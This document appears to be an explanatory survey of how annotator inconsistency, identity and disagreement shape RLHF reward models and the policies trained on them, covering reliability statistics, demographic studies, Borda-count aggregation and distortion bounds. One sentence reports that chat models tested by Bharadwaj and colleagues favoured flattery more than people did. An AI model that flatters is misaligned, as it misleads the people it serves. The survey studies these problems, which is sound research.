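The evidence also concerns ratings, whereas most reward models learn from choices. Someone who rates a polite reply 100 one day and 50 the next may only be using the scale differently. The same person might choose the polite reply over a rude one both times. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one continuation is clearly better. They are more worried about harm, politics and emotional support, where annotators may have to decide what matters as they read.

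### When unstable answers lean one way

Unstable answers don't necessarily damage a reward model. If annotators have no preference between two greetings and choose at random, the Bradley–Terry fit correctly gives both about the same score. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that if a person would choose the first continuation in 75% of contexts, it can be reasonable to train on this as a weak preference. The danger is that people without an opinion may choose an answer for the same irrelevant reason, such as an alarming word in the prompt.

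Ghafouri and colleagues present evidence of such a lean in PluriHarms. They grouped the prompts by theme and measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, compared with random groups of that person's ratings. The half of the annotators whose ratings varied less by this measure rated harm 13.2 points higher on average than the other half. Across annotators, the correlation between variation and average harm rating was −0.65. The researchers conclude that inconsistent annotators are more permissive.

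This conclusion relies on a doubtful measure of inconsistency. Suppose five prompts about cruelty to animals range from mild to extreme. One annotator rates all five around 90, and another rates them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 in order of severity. The second annotator has a lower average and is scored as less consistent because their ratings vary more, though they may just be distinguishing mild prompts from extreme ones. Comparing people with their own random baseline adjusts for how widely they spread their ratings overall, but not for real differences between prompts on the same theme.

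The paper also reports that filtering out the most inconsistent annotators changes the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and shifts average ratings by over 13 points. But 13.2 points is the gap between the average ratings of the more and less consistent halves of the annotators. If both halves supplied equal numbers of ratings, removing one would shift the overall average by only about 6.6 points. In the appendix's simulation with panels of five people, 17 verdicts changed when only the more consistent half voted and 11 when only the less consistent half did. The appendix doesn't explain how these counts relate to the 18.6%. If that percentage combines them, filtering out the inconsistent annotators changes fewer verdicts than reported.

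Developers would find it hard to screen for inconsistency by recruiting different people. Age, sex, race, education, income, politics and several psychological measures explained almost none of the differences in how consistent 97 PluriHarms annotators were within a theme. These traits may still affect what people prefer.

Another objection is that better statistics could handle the problem by separately estimating how reliable each annotator and each item is. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the four types of response need different treatment. They say developers should discard non-attitudes, rewrite questions that cause artefacts, and keep genuine disagreement. They are right that a statistical correction can't repair a badly worded question, but it might still reduce the influence of unreliable answers developers have already collected.

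They estimate that repeating 5% of the items in a $5,000 annotation job would cost another $250. They concede that nobody knows whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent answers produces a better reward model, or how common these problems are in the large datasets that developers use.

### How many people a stable label takes

Averaging several people's judgements reduces the effect of momentary impressions. Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) measured this reduction in *Same Words, Different Judgments*. They took 100 exchanges from PRISM, each with two replies, and had about nine people rate each reply from 1 to 100. Some participants read the replies and others heard a synthetic voice read them aloud.

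The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the replies. The rest comes from differences between people and from chance. For one person's rating of a written reply, the figure was 0.24. If $\rho$ is the reliability of a single rating, the average of $k$ people's ratings has reliability

$$R_k = \frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}.$$

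With $\rho = 0.24$, the average of four people's ratings has a reliability of about 0.56, and the average of nine people's ratings has a reliability of 0.74. A common convention calls values below 0.5 poor, 0.5 to 0.75 moderate, and 0.75 to 0.9 good. Reliability was poor with one rater and moderate with three or four. With nine, it was good for spoken replies (0.81) but just short of good for written ones.

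OpenAI had most InstructGPT comparisons judged by a single contractor. The resulting reward model can still be useful, because training combines evidence from thousands of prompts, and random variation partly cancels out across them. A single label is a greater problem in a test set, where developers treat it as the right answer to one question. Low reliability can come from careless raters or from raters with steady but different tastes.

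When an AI judge gave two replies very different scores, one person's ratings matched the whole panel's verdict on 76% to 78% of prompts. Agreement fell to 49% to 52%, about the same as a coin flip, when the AI scores were nearly equal. Broukhim and colleagues suggest using the AI scores to decide which pairs to send to more people.

Readers and listeners both rated longer replies higher, but the effect was about 40% larger for readers. Both groups received the same words, so the difference must come from reading them rather than hearing them. Unlike listeners, readers can see at a glance which reply is longer. Part of the preference for length may therefore be an artefact of how the ratings were collected, although the difference between the groups was only just statistically significant ($p = 0.045$). The rest of the preference may be partly justified, since the replies weren't deliberately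 padded.

People's choices also depended on whether they read or heard the replies. The two groups favoured the same reply on only 53 of 100 prompts, though they agreed more often when the ratings were further apart. Both groups rated the reply they encountered second slightly higher. Developers can balance the order across annotators, which removes this bias from the average but not from individual judgements.

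### Fatigue and strain

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect that strain from the work shifts annotators' choices. They expect people under sustained distress to prefer replies that offer immediate, unconditional emotional support. Annotators with the same employer, schedule and disturbing material might all shift in the same direction, so checking whether they agree wouldn't reveal the problem.

Even a small shift of this kind could matter. Suppose annotators would otherwise split evenly between a reassuring reply and a more measured one, but a fifth of the choices come from people under strain, who are 15 percentage points more likely to choose reassurance. The overall split becomes 53 to 47, and the fitted reward gap is about 0.12. With $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy favours reassurance by more than 3 to 1.

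These numbers are illustrative, since Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no data from annotators. The evidence they cite for psychological strain comes mostly from content moderation. Their planned pilot would measure emotional language in the output of three related models, which could test their measuring tools but not show that strained annotators had caused any differences.

Participants in Broukhim and colleagues' study worked faster as they went through 20 exchanges, but their ratings didn't drift up or down. This suggests that ordinary fatigue isn't a serious problem in sessions of under an hour. The study doesn't test the hypothesis about distress, because the researchers had removed upsetting material from the replies.

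### Giving suspect choices less weight

Some errors are predictable enough that a developer might try to correct them during training. In one psychology experiment, people read about Linda, a former philosophy student concerned with social justice. Most think she is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, which cannot be true because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

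Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, reduce the influence of such choices with a version of the Bradley–Terry model that has an extra parameter, written here as $\kappa$:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(\kappa\,[r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)]\big), \qquad \kappa = \sigma\big(s(\theta - D)\big).$$

The parameter $\kappa$ is the annotator's assumed rationality. At $\kappa = 1$ the model reduces to the ordinary one, and at $\kappa = 0$ the choice is random and carries no information about the rewards. An AI judge estimates $D$, the probability that a choice reflects a cognitive bias. As $D$ rises past the threshold $\theta$, $\kappa$ falls towards zero, and $s$ controls how sharply it falls.

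Suppose three of four annotators get the Linda question wrong. The ordinary fit then scores the wrong answer 1.1 higher than the correct one. If the judge estimates $\kappa = 0.1$ for the three wrong choices and 0.9 for the correct one, the best fit scores the correct answer about 1.7 higher.

The method works only if the judge distinguishes between the choices. If it treated the whole question as suspect and gave all four choices $\kappa = 0.1$, an exact fit would score the wrong answer 11 points higher than the right one, because less rational annotators would split three to one only if the reward gap were larger. Horter and colleagues make $D$ depend on the answer chosen, mainly to avoid discarding good answers to difficult questions.

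They tested the method on two sets of multiple-choice questions about cognitive biases, one of 205 and the other of 30,000. They simulated the annotators' choices, usually making the biased answer win three times as often as the correct one. They report that the resulting models favoured biased answers less often and did no worse on unrelated tasks. The judge could be systematically wrong about some biases, so they used 20 labelled examples of each type to detect this and reverse its verdicts.

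Unlike the Linda problem, a choice between two poems or two pieces of advice often has no correct answer. An AI judge would need some other standard to decide which annotators had chosen badly, and it could introduce its own biases. The chat models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested favoured flattery much more than people did. A judge with the same bias might give less weight to the annotators who had resisted flattery.

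## How much does an annotator's identity change the judgement?

Two careful annotators with the same instructions may still choose differently because of who they are. Researchers who study this usually record demographic traits such as age, gender, race and education, which are easy to ask about. Identity also includes political and moral views, language, country and expertise. Even two people of the same age, politics and training can have different tastes.

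### Separating group, person and item

The usual tool for measuring such effects is a mixed model. If annotator $j$ belongs to group $k$ and rates item $i$, the model is

$$y_{ij} = \mu + g_k + a_j + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $g_k$ is the group's difference from it, $a_j$ is the annotator's difference from their group's average, $b_i$ is the item's difference from the average item, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is whatever is left. The model is "mixed" because it estimates a fixed number for each group but treats annotators and items as random draws from larger populations. Dividing each part's variance by the total variance gives that part's share.

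Suppose two groups of five people rate many replies on a 100-point scale. The members of group A give average ratings of 20, 35, 50, 65 and 80, and those of group B give 30, 45, 60, 75 and 90. The group averages are 50 and 60. The variance between groups is 25 and the variance within them is 450, so group membership accounts for about 5% of the variance between people. If differences between replies add a variance of 300 and the leftover term adds 225, the total is 1,000. Group membership accounts for 2.5% of that total, individual differences within groups for 45%, differences between replies for 30% and the leftover term for 22.5%.

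The 10-point gap between the groups is real. With 500 such people in each group, it would be more than seven times its standard error. But knowing a person's group barely helps predict their ratings. Guessing 55 for every person's average is typically off by 21.8 points, while guessing their group's average is typically off by 21.2. If we pick one person at random from each group, the person from group A has the higher average 40% of the time.

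A difference between groups changes which replies annotators choose, and so what a reward model learns from those choices, only if the difference varies with the continuation. If group B gives every reply 10 points more than group A does, both groups will still choose the same reply from any pair. Their choices could differ if group B liked religious replies more than group A does. The model above puts differences that vary with the continuation in the leftover term, together with each annotator's own inconsistency. Separating the two requires an extra term for each group's response to each kind of item, and ideally repeated ratings by the same people.

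### Early evidence from rating tasks

*When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) introduces POPQUORN, a dataset covering four language tasks, with 1,484 annotators recruited in samples that matched the US population by sex, age and race. In one task, 262 people rated how offensive 1,500 Reddit comments were, from 1 to 5. The researchers favoured borderline comments, where they expected background to matter most. With other traits held constant, Black participants rated the same comments 0.29 points higher than White participants, and people aged 60 to 64 rated them 0.31 points higher than those under 26. There was no detectable difference between men and women, although some earlier studies had suggested one.

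Pei and Jurgens used a mixed model with a term for the comment but none for the annotator. The model therefore treats one person's 50 ratings as 50 independent pieces of evidence about that person's group, even though one unusually sensitive person can raise all 50. If steady differences between people make up a fifth of the variance that remains after allowing for the comment, the standard errors should be about three times as large, and many of the reported differences would be hard to distinguish from chance.

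Some of the racial difference may also come from how people use rating scales. Black participants tended to rate the same emails as more polite and the same comments as more offensive, so their ratings tended to be higher whether a high number was favorable or unfavorable. If part of this pattern is a habit of giving higher numbers, that part would disappear when annotators choose between two continuations.

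Pei and Jurgens also compared their ratings with an earlier project's scores for the same comments. Those scores had a correlation of 0.66 with White participants' average ratings and about 0.4 with those of Black and Asian participants. Pei and Jurgens infer that the earlier annotators were more likely to be White. But each comment had only about nine ratings, perhaps six from White participants and one from a Black participant, and a single rating is less reliable than an average of six. If the study's agreement figure of 0.29 is taken as the reliability of one rating, this difference alone would reduce a correlation of 0.66 to about 0.42.

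DICES, which Aroyo and colleagues also published in 2023, is better suited to separating the annotator's effect on a rating from the item's. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) uses a part of DICES in which 104 people judged whether 350 conversations with an AI system were safe, with about 100 ratings per conversation. Because nearly everyone judged nearly every conversation, researchers can distinguish a strict annotator from one who happened to see worse conversations.

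### Predicting people the model has never seen

Orlikowski and colleagues, including Pei and Jurgens, tested whether a language model can use demographic traits to predict a person's ratings. They combined the offensiveness and politeness ratings from POPQUORN, the safety ratings from DICES, and two sets of tweet ratings, one for intimacy and one for sentiment. This gave them about 147,000 ratings from 2,614 people. They trained Llama 3 8B with a new final layer, much as developers build a reward model. One version received only the text. Others also received the annotator's age, gender, race and education, an arbitrary ID number for the annotator, or both.

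When the test used new texts but annotators from the training data, the annotators' traits improved predictions slightly and their ID numbers improved them much more. Adding traits to the ID numbers made no substantial difference. That is weaker evidence against demographic effects than it may seem, because race and age don't change during a study. A model that has learned how annotator 72 rates has already learned any effect of that person's traits.

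The test with new annotators is more informative, because the model has to rely on what it has learned about people with similar traits. In that test, the traits gave a negligible improvement over the text alone. Orlikowski and colleagues found that the earlier gain had come mainly from annotators whose combination of traits was unique in the data, so the description identified them as an ID number would.

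This result is compatible with real group differences, as the example with groups A and B shows. POPQUORN's gap of 0.29 points is also modest. If ratings of one comment within each group have a standard deviation of one point, the gap would account for only about 2% of the variance, even with groups of equal size. The model may also have missed a real pattern. Each task had between 104 and 1,481 annotators, so few people had any given combination of four traits, and the researchers didn't include political views.

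The composition of an annotator pool can matter even when group membership predicts individual choices poorly. Suppose 45% of one group and 55% of another choose a reassuring reply over a blunt one. If the groups are equally large, membership explains only 1% of the variance in choices. But a reward model trained on the first group would score the blunt reply 0.2 higher, and one trained on the second would score the reassuring reply 0.2 higher. With $\beta = 0.1$, as in the earlier examples, the best policy would magnify each group's preference to about 7 to 1, in opposite directions. Ali and colleagues tried a real version of this experiment in 2025, training models on different groups' judgements.

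Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) had more success with personal information in *When the Majority is Wrong*. They predicted individual ratings of offensiveness on a scale from 0 to 4. Adding annotators' traits, which here included political stance and the importance of religion, reduced the average error from 0.88 to 0.79. Adding survey answers about their online habits and opinions on toxic content also reduced it to 0.79, and adding both reduced it to 0.69. Adding only numbers that identified the annotators increased the error slightly, from 0.88 to 0.92.

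Fewer than 9% of the combinations of traits and survey answers belonged to more than one annotator, so these profiles could also have worked as identifying numbers. The actual identifying numbers didn't help in Fleisig and colleagues' experiment, but this doesn't show that the individual is unimportant. Fleisig and colleagues suspect that their model made poor use of arbitrary numbers, and Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found the same problem in *You Are What You Annotate*. When they attached an annotator's number to the text, similar models became less accurate. Predictions improved on six of eight datasets when they instead gave each annotator a learned list of numbers for the model to combine with its representation of the text, or built such a list from the person's other labels.

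The survey result suggests that opinions about the subject can be as informative as demographic traits, and Orlikowski and colleagues cite another experiment in which attitudes related to the task mattered more. They also note that demographic effects seem strongest when a text concerns the annotator's own group, as when LGBTQ people judge homophobic comments. Averaging over all comments dilutes this effect, but the effect would still influence choices because it depends on what the text says.

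### PRISM and the choice of topic

The studies above concern ratings of comments, emails and conversations, while *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* links people's profiles to their judgements of continuations. Of 1,500 people who completed a survey, 1,396 then held about 8,000 conversations with 21 language models. They came from many countries and included samples roughly matched to the British and American censuses, but everyone wrote in English, and the pool as a whole was disproportionately White, Western and educated. The researchers asked each person for two conversations about anything, two about something that reflected their values, and two about something controversial in their community. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the person scored each reply.

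Different groups ranked the models differently. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the United States than overall, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. Some of this is probably chance, because these are among the largest shifts for any of the 21 models and the rankings also varied a great deal between random samples of 100 people.

Participants chose what to talk about, so a group may also have rated a model highly because the group asked questions that the model answered well. For example, Zephyr 7B did well in conversations about controversial subjects but not in unguided ones, and Claude 2 did the reverse. To reduce this problem, the researchers based the rankings on participants who had held equal numbers of each type of conversation.

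They also sorted about 70% of the opening messages into 22 topics and tested how well gender, age, region of birth, ethnicity, religion and the type of conversation predicted each topic. Older people asked more about elections and travel, for instance, and people from almost every other region asked less about abortion than Americans did. But on average these factors together explained only 3% of the variance in whether a person chose a topic, and at most 11%.

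The low figures make it less likely that broad topics account for large group differences in ratings. But the group differences may be small enough for topics to explain, and people can ask very different questions about the same topic. The same uncertainty affects another PRISM experiment, in which samples of participants selected the model they rated highest. A model selected by 100 White Americans tended to suit non-White Americans less well than one selected by a representative sample of 100. The researchers say this experiment can't show whether the groups had different preferences or different conversations.

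Different people can give the same reply very different scores. In 40 cases, two or more people happened to rate the same reply to the same message, and their highest and lowest scores were 35.4 points apart on average. Three people asked whether God exists, received the answer "yes", and rated it 71, 17 and 17. When one person received identical replies from different models, their scores were only 5.8 points apart, but this overstates how stable people's ratings are because the identical replies usually appeared together on the screen. The 35-point difference therefore includes changes of mood as well as differences of taste. Forty cases are also too few to compare groups.

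### Community Alignment and differences within countries

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey that used a fixed set of prompts and replies. The researchers surveyed 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples of 3,000 each from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for productivity tips or help with a wedding toast. For each prompt, they chose among four replies, one a default from Meta's Llama 3.3 and three that the researchers had selected to express different values.

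Most of the prompts tested one of two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from a worldwide survey of values. The first contrasts traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, with secular and rational ones. The second contrasts economic and physical security with self-expression. A traditional choice counted as 0, a balanced one as 0.5 and a secular one as 1, with similar scores for the second dimension. Zhang and colleagues averaged each person's scores and found wide variation within every country but little difference between countries.

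The dimensions do separate countries in the original survey, which covers topics such as God, abortion and national pride. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the countries looked alike here because the prompts were everyday and non-political. A country's average answers to a values survey may therefore predict poorly which chatbot replies its people prefer.

The variation within countries is harder to interpret. The main analysis left out every choice of the default reply, which Americans had chosen 61% of the time and Indians 35%. That leaves an average of about three choices per American on each dimension. If people had picked at random among the other three replies, averages of three choices would still have a standard deviation of about 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, so some of the apparent difference between individuals must be noise.

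The researchers also gave the prompts to 21 language models and had GPT-4o classify the replies. In English, the models leaned almost entirely towards secular and self-expressive values. Only 41% of people had average scores at least as high as the lowest model scores on both dimensions. This figure excludes the default reply that Americans chose so often, and it doesn't measure how many of the models' replies people disliked.

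Because models write similar continuations, ordinary preference data can also understate how much people with different identities disagree. If both continuations in a pair are secular, a religious annotator and an atheist may choose the same one, and the data won't show that they differ. When Zhang and colleagues sampled four replies from a model in the usual way, a traditional reply appeared in only 15% of the sets on average. When they asked for four replies that "represent diverse values", the figure rose to 60%.

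Community Alignment, a separate dataset collected with this second method, contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, and the median annotator held 26 conversations, compared with six in PRISM. Researchers need both many annotators per prompt and many conversations per annotator to estimate how much of the variation in choices comes from the group, the person and the item.

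### Accuracy, offence and taste

People agree more about the importance of some qualities in a reply than others. In PRISM's opening survey, participants rated how important it was for a model to be factual, fluent and helpful. The averages were between 86 and 89 out of 100, with standard deviations of about 15. For reflecting the participant's own values, the average was 54 and the standard deviation 26. But people who agree that accuracy is important may still disagree about which reply is accurate.

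Even accuracy varied with background in POPQUORN. In its reading task, 459 people highlighted the answer to a question in a passage, or indicated that there was none. On a scale from 0 to 1, people with graduate degrees scored 0.06 higher than those with only a high school education, and people aged 50 to 54 scored 0.12 higher than those under 26. Scores also differed by race, which Pei and Jurgens relate to unequal access to education. In such a task, a group difference is mostly a difference in error rates, because the passage determines the answer. A developer can deal with it by checking answers or asking more people, without deciding whose view should count. The official answers also need checking. Pei and Jurgens examined 50 cases in which participants hadn't fully matched the official answer, and in eight of them the participants were right and the official answer was wrong.

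Some judgements of offence also depend on knowledge, and an annotator can misunderstand a phrase whatever their values. Fleisig and colleagues cite a study of gang-related tweets in which people familiar with the community's language made better-informed judgements than outsiders.

Information about the annotator helped prediction more for humour and emotion, which leave more room for individual taste. With one of the language models that Deng and colleagues tested, the best use of this information raised accuracy from 54.3% to 58.2% at predicting which of two texts a person would find funnier, and from 63.0% to 70.0% at predicting which emotion they would see in a text. For hate speech, accuracy rose only from 75.1% to 76.7%. But these differences don't reliably measure how subjective each task is, because the annotators of the emotion data had labelled more than 2,000 examples each on average,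 and those of the hate speech data only about 60. The model therefore had far more opportunity to learn the habits of the first group.

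## What does a single reward do with annotators who disagree?

An ordinary reward model gives each continuation one score for everybody, so when annotators disagree, it fits that score to conflicting labels. Suppose 70% of annotators choose continuation A over continuation B nine times in ten, and the other 30% choose A only one time in ten. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward trained on the majority alone would put A 2.20 above B, and a reward trained on the minority alone would put it 2.20 below. If everyone supplies the same number of labels, A wins 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66% of the pooled comparisons, and a reward trained on all of them would put A ln(66/34) = 0.66 above B.

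*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) derives the general rule that the standard loss pushes the model's predicted choices towards the average of the groups' choices, weighted by each group's share of the data. Nobody in this example has a mild preference, but the gap of 0.66 looks like a mild preference for A.

### From a split opinion to a near certainty

Training a policy on this reward magnifies the gap. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a starting model that writes A and B equally often, the best policy favours A by about 760 to 1, so it writes A 99.9% of the time even though annotators chose B in a third of the comparisons.

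The effect is already large when the two groups are nearly equal in size:

| Annotators who lean towards A | Pooled choices for A | How often the best policy writes A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 51% | 50.8% | 58% |
| 55% | 54% | 83% |
| 60% | 58% | 96% |
| 70% | 66% | 99.9% |

These figures depend on the penalty and the starting model. With $\beta = 1$, the policy would write A 66% of the time, in line with the pooled choices. If the starting model wrote B a hundred times as often as A, the policy with $\beta = 0.1$ would write A 88% of the time. Real training also tends to end before it reaches the best policy.

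Near certainty isn't necessarily a mistake. If every preference matters equally, always writing A matches the annotators' choices 66% of the time, whereas writing A 66% of the time and B 34% of the time matches them only 55% of the time. A developer who wants one model to please as many people as possible should have it write A every time. But then the same 30% of people get the continuation they like less on every such prompt, and nothing in the reward model shows that they exist.

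### Slight and strong preferences

A choice shows which continuation a person prefers, but not how strongly. Suppose 60% of annotators slightly prefer A, with a utility (how much they gain from a continuation) of 1 for A and 0 for B. The other 40% strongly prefer B, with a utility of 0 for A and 10 for B. If everybody always picks their favourite, A wins 60% of the comparisons and gets the higher reward, even though its average utility is 0.6 and B's is 4.

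*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. A reward model trained on their choices leads the chatbot to mention the grant less often. This saves most users a little reading, but it may deprive poorer students of information they need to pay for college.

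More data of the same kind wouldn't help. If the 40% had a utility of 1 for B instead of 10, they would make the same choices, but A would now have the higher average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from such comparisons, however many there are.

The proof assumes that annotators always pick their favourite. If they instead follow the Bradley–Terry model with the example's utilities, people who slightly prefer A choose it only 73% of the time, and people who strongly prefer B almost never choose A. A then wins 44% of the comparisons, so B gets the higher reward. Some inconsistency in people's choices is therefore useful, because it shows which preferences are weak. A developer who removes inconsistent annotators may also remove this information.

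But as a preference gets stronger, it soon has little further effect on choices. If A had a utility of 3 for the first group, they would choose it 95% of the time, and A would win 57% of all comparisons, even though B's average utility would still be more than twice A's.

It is debatable whether strong preferences should count for more. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. The calculation also treats one person's 10 as ten times another person's 1, but choices between texts cannot establish a common scale for different people, however many are collected.

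### Ranking by average win rate

With more than two continuations, the fitted reward depends on how each one does against all the others. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the standard fit ranks continuations by their Borda count, named after a voting rule. For $n$ continuations, it amounts to the average win rate:

$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{b \neq a} P(a \succ b).$$

The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model that can give any continuation any score.

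Suppose 60% of annotators rank three continuations A, B, C from best to worst, and 40% rank them B, C, A. Everyone chooses according to their ranking.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A beats both B and C head to head, but B has the highest average win rate because everyone prefers it to C. No three scores can reproduce all three win rates, so the fitted rewards only approximate them. The fitted reward of B is about 0.31 higher than that of A, so the reward model predicts that annotators choose A over B 42% of the time, although they actually do so 60% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy produces B about 21 times as often as A. If the developer removes C from the comparisons, the best policy produces A about 58 times as often as B.

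Voting theorists call an option that beats every other one head to head a Condorcet winner. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes failing to choose it as a known weakness of Borda's rule that RLHF inherits. Whether the outcome is wrong depends on what the developer wants. B is the first choice of 40% of annotators and the second choice of the rest, while A is the last choice of 40%, so B is arguably the better compromise.

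The influence of C, which nobody ranks first, is harder to defend. Developers usually sample continuations from a language model, so C's influence depends on how often the model generates it. If the developer draws both members of each pair independently, B gets the highest reward when C makes up more than a fifth of the samples, and A gets it when C makes up less. A change to the language model or its sampling settings can therefore change which group's favourite gets the highest reward, even when the annotators' opinions stay the same.

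Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda's rule can also give annotators an incentive to misreport their preferences. If the 60% pretended to prefer C to B, B's average win rate would fall to 40% and their favourite, A, would win. A contractor who sees a few pairs at a time has little reason or opportunity to do this, but an organised group of users voting on a public site might.

### Compromises nobody wanted

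Pooling can also favour an option that falls between two annotators' preferences. Dumoulin and colleagues simulated two people, one who liked iced coffee and one who liked hot, choosing between coffees of different temperatures. The model trained on their pooled choices favoured lukewarm coffee. The first person prefers lukewarm coffee to hot, and the second prefers it to iced, so it wins many comparisons even though it is neither person's favourite.

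The researchers repeated the experiment with sentences. One simulated annotator favoured sentences like those of a language model trained on short sentences (up to 20 tokens), and the other favoured sentences like those of a model trained on long ones (30 to 50 tokens). Each judged about half of some 33,000 pairs. The policy trained on all the choices wrote medium-length sentences much more often than either of those models did. When the researchers simulated a single annotator who liked both short and long sentences, the policy learned to write both. The medium-length sentences therefore came from mixing two annotators' choices, not from the variety of lengths they liked.

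A similar compromise appears with real labels when annotators follow different instructions. In Anthropic's published data, some labels record which reply was more helpful and others which was less harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model on each kind of label and one on both. They tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

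| Training labels | Preferred the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Agreed with annotators on which reply was more helpful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model judged helpfulness nearly as well as the first model, but it preferred the harmful answer about seven times as often as the second model did. A developer would probably not choose this balance deliberately. The conflict came from the two sets of instructions, so the annotators needn't have disagreed about anything. Under the definitions used for annotator bias, this conflict is an elicitation artefact rather than a group difference.

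The comparison with voting has limits. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* cites Dai and Fleisig's observation that an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model can write an enormous range of texts and changes as developers collect more data. A reward model must also score continuations that no annotator has compared, so its errors depend both on how it generalises and how it combines votes.

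### How much average utility can be lost?

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much average utility a training method can lose by relying on comparisons. It defines a method's distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces, in the worst possible population. A distortion of 2 means that the method could lose half of the achievable utility.

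They assume that each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for each continuation and follows their own Bradley–Terry model:

$$P_i(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\big(\lambda\,[u_i(y_1) - u_i(y_2)]\big).$$

Here $\lambda$ measures how reliably people choose what they prefer, and is unrelated to the penalty weight $\beta$. At $\lambda = 4.6$, a person picks a continuation with a utility of 1 over one with a utility of 0 99% of the time. The results assume a single prompt, unlimited comparisons and a policy that can learn any probabilities, so they do not address generalisation between prompts.

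Some loss is unavoidable. If each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\lambda}}{1-e^{-\lambda}},$$

which is about 2.34 at $\lambda = 4.6$ and close to $\lambda/2$ when $\lambda$ is large. To see why, imagine that 2.3% of people have a utility of 1 for one special continuation and 0 for all the others. Everybody else has a utility of 0 for the special continuation and 0.01 for each of the others. The few choose the special one nearly every time they see it, while the many lean very slightly against it. These tendencies cancel out, so every pair of continuations splits 50–50. The special continuation has 2.3 times the average utility of any other, but the data look like coin flips and give no clue as to which one it is.

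RLHF does worse than this minimum. Without a KL limit on how far the policy can move from the starting model, its distortion can reach about $\lambda$ when $\lambda$ is large, but it never exceeds the square of the expression above. That square is about 5.5 at $\lambda = 4.6$. The same bounds apply to DPO.

A KL limit makes the worst case grow exponentially with $\lambda$. The proof uses three continuations. In a version with round numbers and $\lambda = 4.6$, 96% of people have utilities of 1 for C, 0.2 for A and 0 for B, and the remaining 4% have a utility of 1 for B and 0 for the others. B beats C in 4.9% of comparisons, mainly because of the 4%, and A beats C in 4.4%. If nearly all the comparisons involve C, the fitted reward is higher for B than for A, even though people would choose A over B 69% of the time. This does no harm as long as the policy can write C, which has the highest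 reward. But if the starting model almost never writes C, the KL limit prevents the policy from learning to, and training moves it from A towards B, even though A's average utility is nearly five times B's.

This worst case arises only when the continuations in the comparisons are very different from those the starting model writes. Gölz and colleagues leave open what happens when the two sets of continuations match, as they roughly do when a developer collects comparisons of its own model's output. The result is more worrying for developers who reuse preference data that others collected with a different model.

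If the two continuations in a pair aren't drawn independently, the distortion of RLHF has no upper limit, whatever the value of $\lambda$. Gölz and colleagues apply this warning to Chatbot Arena, which fits the same kind of model to visitors' votes and deliberately shows new and highly ranked language models more often.

They compare RLHF with Nash learning from human feedback, which doesn't fit a reward. It looks for a policy that no other permitted policy would beat in more than half of comparisons. In the example with three rankings, that policy would always write A. Its distortion equals the unavoidable minimum, with or without a KL limit and however the developer samples the pairs. At $\lambda = 4.6$, it therefore achieves at least 43% of the best possible average utility. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the guarantee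 to each of several groups when the policy can respond differently to each.

All these bounds describe the worst possible population, and actual losses may be much smaller. When Brodkey and colleagues simulated choices from people's ratings of four coffees, Nash learning had an average distortion of 1.28 for the group it served worst. No comparable measurement exists for a commercial chatbot, because nobody knows the users' utilities. A high average can also hide a group that does badly, which is the subject of Chakraborty and colleagues' theorem.

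### What a small group loses

Chakraborty and colleagues compare the policy trained on the pooled reward with the policy a group would get if developers trained only on its own choices. They score both by the group's own reward, minus the usual KL penalty, and call the difference the alignment gap. For a group $u$, they state the bound

$$\text{gap} \;\geq\; \frac{c}{\beta^2}\,\varepsilon\,\big(1-\eta(u)\big),$$

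where $\eta(u)$ is the group's share of the data, $\varepsilon$ measures how distinctive its choices are, and $c$ collects several constants that depend on the model. The gap is larger for smaller and more distinctive groups.

With two groups, $\varepsilon(1-\eta)$ is the distance between a group's own rate of choosing A and the pooled rate that the single reward represents. In the opening example, the groups choose A 90% and 10% of the time, so $\varepsilon$ is 0.8. The minority supplies 30% of the data, which makes the pooled rate 66%. The single reward is therefore off by 0.56 for the minority, more than twice the 0.24 for the majority.

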